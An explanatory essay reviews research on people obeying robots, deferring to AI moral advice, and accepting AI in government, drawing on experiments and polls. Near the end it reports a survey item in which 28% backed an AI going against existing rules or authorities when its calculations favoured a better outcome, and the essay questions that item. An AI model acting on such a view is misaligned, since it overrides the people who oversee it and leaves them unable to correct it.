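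The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers considered for why participants followed the robot. They may have known that the fire posed no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Only the last explanation is close to obedience, and in that case the authority would be the experimenter.

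In a later experiment, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot in a computer-simulated emergency directed participants one way while animated people went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. An explanation gives people a reason to believe the robot, so this result also fits reliance better than obedience.

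### Pressure from groups of robots

People can conform without being ordered to. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The correct answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about a third of the time.

Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with three Nao robots in place of the actors. Adults conformed to a group of humans but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots, getting 87% of the answers right alone but 75% with the robots there. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'.

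Adults can conform to robots when the answer is less obvious. In another 2018 experiment, Nicole Salomons and colleagues had 30 people play a card game with no objectively correct choice alongside three small robots. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their own to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't. Many stopped switching after the robots turned out to be wrong.

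These adults seem to have treated the robots as sources of information that could lose credibility. They apparently didn't mind being the odd one out among machines. The children are harder to interpret, because they may have wanted to fit in with the robots or believed that robots are good at measuring lines.

### Whether the robot borrows its authority

Someone who renames files because a Nao robot tells them to may be obeying the university running the experiment. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about many earlier experiments, in which a researcher introduced the robot as an experimenter or a coach. The paper also describes a robot built to look like a famous professor, which got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box, but only if they already knew of the professor's achievements. People often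 disobey robots without such backing. They ignored one that asked them to keep a safe social distance, and children have abused robots that asked them to move aside.

Participants' responses in the file-renaming experiment partly support the objection. Vice reports that 76% considered the robot a legitimate authority, though they struggled to say why. Some realized that a person was controlling it from another room. Several became nervous or guilty when it said it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, and one begged it not to. They seem to have cared what the absent scientist would think. The researchers, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, suggested that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person.

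Geiskkovitch and colleagues tested the objection more directly by comparing a robot that seemed autonomous with one that a person openly controlled. If participants were obeying a human operator, they should have obeyed the remote-controlled robot more, but the researchers found no such effect. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because the groups were small and a university ran the experiment in both cases.

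The radar study went further by having the experimenter leave the room after introducing the robot as a coach. Its robots ran on their own programming, and participants didn't know that anyone was watching. They still practised for nearly ten minutes after asking to stop. So people can comply with a robot without a human supervisor nearby, although a human had told these participants that the robot was their coach.

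Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a robot called Pepper try to change people's answers in memory and attention tasks. Pepper played either a helpful peer or the experimenter, who could reward or fine participants. It was less persuasive as the experimenter. In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson suggested that people might not see a robot as a legitimate authority. However, Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that a human experimenter introduced Pepper when it played the peer, but no researcher was in the room when it played the experimenter. Pepper may have been more persuasive as a peer partly because a person had vouched for it.

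In the field study *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot at the exit of a building to direct people another way. About 60% of passers-by complied, though nobody had told them the robot was entitled to do this. Those who complied saw the robot as less aggressive than those who refused did, so fear is not an obvious explanation. They might have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

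Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone. In an online experiment, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of a robot museum guide and imagined being the visitor. One version of the robot gave short, fixed replies. The other chatted freely, paused for varying lengths of time before answering, and detected things behind it. People agreed to slightly more of the second robot's four requests (an average of 3.53, against 3.42 for the first), but they felt that it had slightly less authority.

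To agree to a request, participants only had to watch a 30-second clip of an actor carrying it out. Nearly everyone "donated" 1,000 yen. Compliance was very high in this experiment, but participants felt little duty to obey. When Chang and colleagues asked why they had complied, most said that the requests were reasonable and easy. Most also said that they had a right to decide for themselves, whether or not the robot had authority. A few thought the robot had authority because it represented the museum or a real person.

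The objection is mostly right that a robot's authority comes from the institution behind it, but human authority often does too. The man in the lab coat had no personal right to make people rename files, and they obeyed him because of the role the university had given him, as they obey a police officer because of the badge. The experiments suggest that an institution can pass some of its authority to a machine, though usually less than it can pass to a person. If a person and a machine give conflicting instructions, people may well obey the person, as the Hungarian students did when they hesitated to switch off a pleading Nao but then followed the experimenter's instructions.

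The alien has no human institution behind it, so none of this applies to it. If the townspeople obeyed it, they would be responding to its power, knowledge or manner, unless the mayor had told them to obey.

### Algorithmic managers

Many people already take instructions from software at work. Companies such as Uber use it to assign jobs, evaluate workers and penalize them for alleged misconduct. This practice, known as algorithmic management, has advantages over laboratory experiments for studying authority because the instructions and penalties are real. But it makes people's motives harder to separate. A driver who accepts a trip because refusing might lose her future work is responding to the company's power over her income, whether or not she thinks the software has a right to direct her.

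In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, including one with real financial incentives, participants followed unethical instructions less closely when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human supervisor with the same formal power. In one experiment, participants played human-resources officers who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for a single parent. Their supervisor, who would also evaluate their performance, told them to cut $4,151 because single parents were likely to take more days off. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind, which seemed to explain part of the difference.

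*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people were less likely to follow advice to behave well when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. They also worried less about how the AI would judge them. People who tended to see machines as humanlike complied more, as did people whose AI supervisor seemed more human. AI supervisors thus appear to have less influence whether they ask for good or bad behavior, as the confrontation theory would predict if people don't much mind disappointing a machine.

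The shock experiment seems to contradict this, since people obeyed the robot and the professor equally often. But its groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference. The robot was also in the room with participants, while the AI supervisors mostly appeared in written scenarios, and people might find it harder to refuse a machine that is facing them.

Most of the machines in these experiments could also say little. The Nao that supervised file renaming had a few prompts and some replies improvised by its hidden operator, and the robot coaches ignored any question their script didn't cover. A supervisor built on a modern language model could answer each objection, remember what had worked before and talk to thousands of employees at once. The museum experiment's results weakly suggest that conversation might help such a supervisor a little, but its chatty robot differed from the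 other robot in more than conversation. A proper test would give a language model and a human supervisor the same orders, the same power to penalize and the same freedom to argue.

Workers can also learn to manipulate software that they can't argue with. Some Uber drivers have agreed to log off together so that the app would register a shortage of cars and raise fares, though the software still controlled who got which trip.

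## Whether people accept moral advice and judgments from software

Algorithmic managers give workers orders, but people also ask software for moral advice, such as whether to break a promise to a relative, which they can then ignore. Early research suggested that most people wanted to keep machines out of moral decisions altogether. People seemed much more receptive in later studies, where they could read the software's answers.

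### Machines with power over life and death

Kurt Gray, who had worked on the mind-perception survey, and Yochanan Bigman reported nine studies of Americans and Canadians in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). In most of the studies, participants read about either a person or a machine making a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

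| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants preferred the human even when the machine made the same choice with the same result, including when the child recovered, so their preference may not have come only from expecting machines to decide badly. When children died, participants were not enthusiastic about the humans either.

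Bigman and Gray thought people objected to the machine partly because it seemed to lack a mind. Participants gave the parole computer, CompNet, a moderate score for the ability to think and plan (2.73, against 3.88 for a human committee) and a very low one for the ability to feel (1.20, against 3.70). In the statistical models, these lower scores accounted for some of the aversion, and in several studies for most of it. In the mind-perception survey, a character's ability to feel mattered mainly to whether people thought it deserved protection. Here it also seemed to affect whether people thought it should judge others, perhaps because they want a judge to have some compassion.

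That evidence is correlational, and a more direct test was inconclusive. Participants heard HealthComp, the surgery computer, either speak in a flat voice or speak expressively and claim to have emotions. The expressive version raised its score for feeling only from 1.14 to 1.95, and people found its decisions about as unacceptable as before. They may not have believed that the computer had emotions.

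A higher success rate made HealthComp more acceptable, but only when people could compare it with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants wanted HealthComp to decide, compared with 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95%. When participants read about only one of them, the higher success rate made no detectable difference to how acceptable they found it.

Most people wanted the machine only to advise. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide about the surgery after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide.

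Bigman and Gray didn't test decisions without a moral side, so people may dislike machines making any weighty decision, not just moral ones. Participants also weren't given the machines' reasons. They read that HealthComp "decides to perform the surgery", but not why. Language models made it possible to show people a moral argument written by a machine.

### How good people think the answers are

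In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues hid the source of the arguments. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a computer's conversation from a person's. The moral version limits the conversation to morality, and in a variant the judge decides whose answers are better.

The researchers used ten short scenarios, including an armed robbery and a man wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why each act was or wasn't wrong, and picked the best answer for each scenario. They paired these with the first answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written one of them. Only seven guessed that an AI was involved.

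Participants thought the AI's answers were more intelligent, fair, virtuous and trustworthy than the student's, and agreed with them more. The advantage was moderate, since on average they picked the AI's answer as more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than the student's, and as more trustworthy in one and a half more. They saw no difference in compassion.

When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass for human, possibly because its answers were too good. But participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the AI's apparent advantage.

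Undergraduates are also a weak comparison group. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

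Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o might have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. They avoided this problem by using GPT-4 and 20 columns published after its release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so style was less likely to explain which advice people preferred. People who didn't know the source chose the AI's advice as more useful 57% of the time. A panel of 11 academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but with so few panelists, this can't be distinguished from an even split.

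Meincke and colleagues then tested how much the source of the advice mattered to 642 people. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to consult an AI over a human expert in 27% of cases. Another group read advice from both, labelled by source, and favoured the AI's in 47% of cases. A third group read the advice without labels and favoured the AI's in 54%.

People who hadn't seen the advice said whom they would rather ask, while those who had seen it said which advice was more useful. Comparing their answers therefore can't show that reading good advice removes people's aversion to AI, because someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to talk to a person. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is sounder. In that comparison, labelling lowered the share of people who chose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

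Newer models have since surpassed those used in all these experiments. The experiments also measured what readers thought of the advice, not whether it was right. A confident, well-organized answer to a moral question can be wrong, and readers have no list of correct answers to check it against.

### Whether the advice changes people's minds

People can be influenced by an adviser they don't admire. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. The advice was sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments shifted towards the advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect on them. Telling people that advice comes from AI may therefore do little to protect them from bad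 advice.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's, though it didn't affect every decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems than whether to sacrifice a stranger. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for keeping the promise and for breaking it. The researchers told some of their 189 British participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher.

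People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The supposed author of the advice did not significantly affect their answers, although participants thought the philosopher was more reliable and, when the advice was generous, more trustworthy.

In their next experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions of their own. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one participant who asked about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. The people who received useless advice trusted AdviceAI much less than the others did. But when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a promise, it influenced both groups about equally.

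To test whether the quality of the arguments had persuaded people, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. The absurd version warned that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price. The version without reasons, which recommended the sale and restated the facts, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Adding good reasons made no significant difference, while absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

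Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, without really weighing the argument. But the version with no reasons may still have hinted at one, because it reminded participants that the stranger would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to break the promise. However, the researchers cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues that also found that a justification added nothing, in a life-and-death dilemma.

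### When reasons matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found the opposite. They adapted Asch's conformity experiment for 165 people in Russia, replacing its line-length comparisons with 18 moral dilemmas. On 12 of these, participants heard answers that the researchers expected them to reject. Some heard the answers from six actors on a video call. Others heard them from a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI, either with no justification or with one or two sentences of it. A control group answered alone.

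The researchers measured conformity by how close each person's answers were to a set of reference answers. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 for the human majority. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so an AI that gave reasons seemed to influence people about as much as a group of humans.

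The numbers from this measure are hard to rely on until the researchers clarify it. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, and the scripted answers contradicted that group's usual answers. If both statements are right, a small distance should mean that someone resisted the pressure. The researchers may just have described the measure badly.

The interviews are easier to understand, and they fit the researchers' interpretation. People who had heard the AI's reasons often described it as knowledgeable about ethics, and one said it had confirmed that he was on the right track. Those who had heard only its answers tended to think it was badly trained. Some said it had no authority at all. "I am unquestionably superior to AI," one said. Another said that a crowd might judge him, but asked what an AI was going to do to him.

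Participants answered aloud and also filled in a private form. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that didn't. People apparently said things they didn't believe in order to please the humans, but felt little need to please the AI, so if the AI changed someone's answer, it probably changed their mind too.

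Reasons may have mattered here but not in the experiments with AdviceAI because AdviceAI's recommendations were more plausible. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a bit selfish but not strange, so a bare recommendation may have seemed good enough. The robotic voice kept giving answers that most people thought wrong, and without an explanation they could put these down to a malfunction. If so, a reason mainly stops people from dismissing an answer that would otherwise look like a mistake.

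### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers would like people to consult an "artificial moral adviser", which is software designed to help people make ethical decisions. It might point out a user's biases, ask questions as Socrates did, or recommend what to do.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas such as a patient refusing treatment. A medical ethicist scored the possible responses to each case on four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked which response was right overall. The program then looked for a rule that would reproduce her judgments and applied it to new cases. But it needed one correct answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A doctor who consulted it would get an estimate of one ethicist's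 opinion.

Although language models learn from many people, there is a deeper objection to relying on them for moral judgments. Most people readily believe a physicist about states of matter they have never seen, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Several philosophers think that people who defer in this way don't understand why the act is wrong, and so don't get better at judging the next case. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that it is easier for AI to help people act as if they were cleverer than to make them cleverer.

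The objection is weaker if the adviser only supplies considerations for users to weigh themselves, but the experiments with AdviceAI suggest that many users don't weigh them. One could also reply that if some people really are wiser about ethics, ignoring their advice would be foolish, just as it is foolish to ignore a doctor's diagnosis.

People also care about what kind of ethics an adviser follows. In separate work published in 2025, Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. People also trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, such as sacrificing one person to save several. They expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans, so they may distrust an AI adviser before it has given any advice. One participant in the Russian experiment described the AI as a "soulless machine" that calculates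 how many people to save.

This suspicion is understandable, because a patient may agree that a hospital should save as many lives as possible and still not want a doctor who would let her die to save two others. Myers and Everett also found that even when people agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

### Enforcing rules instead of making them

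People may be more comfortable with software that applies someone else's moral rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, ran five experiments about companies that had to meet ethical standards. In one, participants read about an athletic shoe maker that had put either an executive or an AI in charge of checking its factories. They were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale).

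The researchers think this is because an AI has nothing to gain from cheating. In an experiment about a bank, participants suspected the AI of hidden motives less than they suspected the executive (3.02 against 4.36). The apparent lack of feeling that counted against the parole computer may therefore be an advantage in an inspector, because it would make the machine hard to bribe.

A further experiment gave less clear results. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If the AI's advantage came from people suspecting the executive of hidden motives, this should have removed it, but the AI kept a similar small lead. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people still suspected the executive more, and their measurements support this. People might also have had some other reason to prefer the AI.

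The human in these experiments was an executive at a company that paid its executives according to profit, a much less appealing alternative to the AI than Bigman and Gray's doctor. The last experiment dropped the executive and had 302 people rate whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. So people accepted the AI more readily for enforcing standards than for setting them, but did not favour it over the human for either.

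When explaining their answers, 35% of participants who considered enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who considered setting standards. About half of the second group said moral decisions need a human because they involve emotion or are too complex or subjective.

An inspector's authority is also easier to explain. A factory's duty to stop using forced labour comes from the law or from the company's promise, and Evalu8 only checks whether the factory has complied. But real rules are seldom that clear. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a worker who owes money to a recruiter is free to leave, and software that decides enough of these cases is partly making the rules.

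### Liking an answer without giving up the decision

The man with the laptop could think a chatbot's answer was wiser than his brother's. He could also drift towards its view while insisting that he doesn't trust chatbots, and still be horrified if it sold the laptop without asking him. These reactions would be consistent, because judging an answer's quality, being influenced by it, and objecting to losing control of the decision are different things.

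People in the experiments also combined these attitudes. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, the Americans who preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to the students' rated their willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice at an average of only 2.38 out of 5. AdviceAI influenced people even when they had good reason to think it was useless. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a recommendation from HealthComp, but almost none wanted it to decide alone.

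Letting software decide also requires more confidence than liking its answer, because a reader can inspect a piece of advice and reject it, but someone who hands over the decision has to trust answers she hasn't seen yet. She may also want somebody to blame if it goes wrong. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Five perceived qualities together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found a use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and whether they thought it reduced accountability.

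Attitudes may also have changed since 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Zheng and colleagues' surveys show that some people now regularly ask one for moral advice. None of these experiments measured all three responses in the same people with the same software, so it isn't certain how much of the difference comes from the question asked and how much from when it was asked.

Leaving the final decision to a human may protect people less than they expect. The 64 people who wanted the doctor to decide after hearing from HealthComp presumably assumed she would weigh its recommendation. If she accepts whatever seems good enough, as AdviceAI's users did, HealthComp will in effect make many of the decisions they wanted her to make.

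## Whether people would let software govern

A program that made laws would bind even people who had never agreed to it, whereas patients can refuse a treatment that a program recommends. Pollsters have asked about roles for AI in government ranging from explaining a local budget to sitting in parliament, and journalists often report an answer about one role as if it were about another. In most surveys, support for AI falls as its proposed role carries more power, though a few well-known polls seem to show the opposite.

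### The much-quoted 58%

The best-known figure comes from *How the World Lives with AI*, which reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This measures trust, not whether people would give software any power. The report draws on Global Dialogues, an online survey of about a thousand people from around 70 countries, run several times a year. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the survey, gathers public views on AI and has funders that include Google.org and the Omidyar Network.

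Participants seem to have rated chatbots and elected officials separately, rather than comparing them as that wording suggests. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures. The project's own *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes asking people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. The project's research director, Agnew, reports that 56.6% trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, in answer to a question about chatbots alone. So 58% is almost certainly the share who trusted chatbots, not the share who trusted them more than politicians.

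If 58% trusted chatbots and 28% trusted representatives, then between 30% and 58% trusted chatbots but not representatives. The share would be 30% if everyone who trusted representatives also trusted chatbots, and 58% if nobody trusted both.

The figure was lower when the project asked for a direct comparison, with between 36.6% and 38% of participants agreeing that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58% for what seems to be the same question, but this conflicts with all the project's other reports and is probably a mistake. The trust rating also varies, and is 50% in *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combined three rounds of the survey.

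These answers do not show that participants want chatbots to govern, because a person can believe that software would make better decisions than a leader without wanting it to replace that leader. Participants also trusted the makers of chatbots (about 34%) much less than the chatbots themselves, and a government that relied on a chatbot would also be relying on the company that made it.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that its survey is not a nationally representative poll. It recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the survey's ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35, and the participants overall were more urban and more used to technology than most people.

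### Help with decisions

The 2026 finding that fewer than 4% of people would let AI make political choices for them comes from that ninth round, which included 1,103 people from 69 countries. When asked how they would most like decisions in their community to be handled, 49.7% chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision, and 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them.

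Participants were naming their favourite option, so this figure leaves out anyone who would have accepted an AI's decision as a second choice. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* nonetheless reports it as the share "willing" to let AI choose. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, which suggests that many participants objected to handing the decision to anyone, human or AI. CleanTechnica also misreads people's preference for AI help with decisions such as setting taxes and granting liquor licences as a wish for AI to make those decisions.

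For several kinds of public decision, more people wanted help from AI than from a human. The shares were 47.8% and 28.0% for spending local taxes, and 46.7% and 35.8% for local services. People may have been thinking of convenience, since a chatbot can explain a budget outside office hours.

Help from AI can come close to delegation. In the same round, 30.6% of participants were comfortable with AI writing their arguments and 26.6% with AI representing those arguments, but only 9.5% would let AI go to a meeting in their place. While 38.0% would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on that common ground. An AI that decides which points a divided town agrees on could still influence the result, much as AdviceAI swayed people who believed they were judging for themselves.

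Surveys about parliaments show a similar preference for assistance. *Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, asking separately about AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Respondents in both countries were cautious about both ideas but preferred the first, and British respondents were especially opposed to the second. The two answers had a correlation of only 0.5, so many people who would accept AI helping politicians decide would not accept it deciding for them.

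### Final decisions about individuals

Governments also make decisions about individuals, such as who gets parole. In July and August 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults about AI's role in such decisions, both public and private. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. For each decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part.

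Of these people, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. They had volunteered for online surveys and were not a random sample, but the researchers weighted their answers to match the population.

One explanation is that people expect AI to make mistakes. The Collective Intelligence Project tried to rule this out by asking participants to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Some participants may not have believed the premise. But at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans and not the AI, which is a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy.

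That reason would not rule out every non-human ruler, since an alien that settled in the town and drank from its reservoir would also have to live with the water rules.

People were somewhat more open to software that applies rules humans have already made. A third (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules to reach a quick answer than attend a longer meeting in person. This fits the experiments on AI inspectors, in which people accepted AI more readily for enforcing standards than for setting them. But many people want human oversight even for routine services. Nearly two-thirds wanted it built into digital public services in a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG.

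In the table, a larger share of people trust AI than would take its help, and a smaller share still would let it decide. The questions and samples differ, so the exact size of each drop means little. The two rows about community decisions are answers to a single question, and people could choose only one.

| What people would accept or prefer | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a chatbot to act in their best interests | Global Dialogues, 2025 | 58% |
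| Would most like AI to help them understand community decisions | Global Dialogues, 2026 | 49.7% |
| Would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision | US adults, 2026 | 34% |
| Would let AI assist with parole but not make the final decision | US adults, 2026 | 26% |
| Would let AI make the final decision on hiring or parole unsupervised | US adults, 2026 | Under 10% |
| Would most like AI to make community decisions for them | Global Dialogues, 2026 | 3.7% |

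### Seats in parliament and the power to make laws

Some of the highest support comes from polls about having AI write a country's laws, where almost nobody would be in favor if support kept falling in this way.

IE University in Spain ran two surveys before the release of ChatGPT. In 2019, a quarter of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) reports that about half of Europeans approved, from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to about 65% in Spain. In China, about 75% approved, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Each country had about 250 respondents on average, so sampling error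 alone could move a national figure by six points either way.

König points out a more serious problem. The 2021 question combined two proposals, having fewer politicians and giving AI a role in parliament. Someone who wanted a smaller parliament could say yes without having any interest in AI. Similarly, a townsperson who was sick of the council might agree to replace half of it with the alien, but might have agreed just as readily to leave those seats empty.

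König ran his own survey of a representative online panel in Germany, asking separately about three levels of power: AI in public administration, AI that assists with political decisions and AI that takes decisions in place of politicians. Germans were sceptical overall about using AI in politics. Almost half of Germans had approved of IE's proposal in the earlier survey, so its wording probably explains part of that result, though the two surveys also differed in date and method.

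A more recent American poll is harder to dismiss. In 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely voters under 40 about transferring most lawmaking power to an AI. 41% supported the idea and 49% opposed it. News reports that omit the age limit make this sound like the view of the whole electorate.

Fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI decide on a loan, so it would be odd if four in ten young voters really wanted it to write the banking laws. Age may explain part of the gap, but people may also be comparing AI with different alternatives. Those asked about a loan may think of a bank employee who can listen to an explanation, while those asked about lawmaking may think of Congress. Some respondents may also have told pollsters that software should replace politicians as a way to complain about them, since the answer had no consequences.

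Pollsters could test this by asking some respondents about giving lawmaking power to an AI and others about giving it to citizens picked by lottery. If both proposals won about 41%, most of the support would be for getting rid of the current lawmakers. If the AI did much better, people would seem to want something that only software offers.

Global Dialogues included a question about an even greater power. According to *Democracy and AI*, 28% of participants thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when its calculations show that this would turn out better. That condition may explain much of the support, because participants who took the better outcome for granted had little reason to object. They might have answered differently if the question had said that the AI would sometimes be wrong and that nobody could overrule it.

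### Distrust and impartiality

Any support for letting software govern may come from people being fed up with politicians. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round, 48.7% of participants said one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted by CleanTechnica, contrasts politicians, who often seem distant and self-interested, with chatbots, which are always available and patiently answer every question.

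Pickering and colleagues found that, in both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to accept AI in parliament. We would expect the opposite if distrust of government were the main cause of support for AI. König found that Germans with populist views, who tend to be hostile to political elites, seemed to oppose AI in political decisions.

These results make sense if people consider who would control the software. A voter who thinks ministers are corrupt has reason to expect them to buy a rigged program or ignore an honest one. She could trust the chatbot on her phone and still distrust the one her government chose. The distrust explanation may fit polls like IE's, in which people could imagine politicians disappearing, better than surveys in which AI joins a parliament that the same politicians still run.

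A second explanation is that software seems impartial. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% chose an AI system and about 31% chose a person, CleanTechnica reports. An AI has no relatives to favor and no election to win, which is also why people suspected an AI inspector of fewer hidden motives than an executive. But Sebo warns that a chatbot can seem neutral while giving one side of a disputed question. The company or government that controls it may also have interests of its own.

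Support also depends heavily on people's attitudes to AI itself. In the surveys by Pickering and colleagues, support was higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and felt able to use it, and lower among people who feared it. Women and older people were more sceptical.

Political ideology doesn't consistently predict these views. People on the right were more supportive in the UK, but in Japan the link was weak or reversed. In the United States, the gap between the parties reversed within two years. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence had barely changed, so people may have been reacting to which party seemed friendlier to the technology.

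### What people think democracy is for

Some people judge a government mainly by its results, and others also care how it makes decisions. Political scientists distinguish output legitimacy, which comes from delivering what people want, from input legitimacy, which comes from giving them a say. Throughput legitimacy comes between the two and depends on whether the process is open, fair and accountable. An AI could do well on output legitimacy but badly on the other two.

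König expected people who value political debate to be less willing to let AI replace it in government. In his view, AI is good at finding the best way to reach a goal that someone has already set, whereas much of politics consists of arguing about the goal. A program could work out the cheapest way to protect a town from floods, but the townspeople would still have to decide whether they cared more about flood protection or a new school, and the losing side would want the chance to reopen the argument next year.

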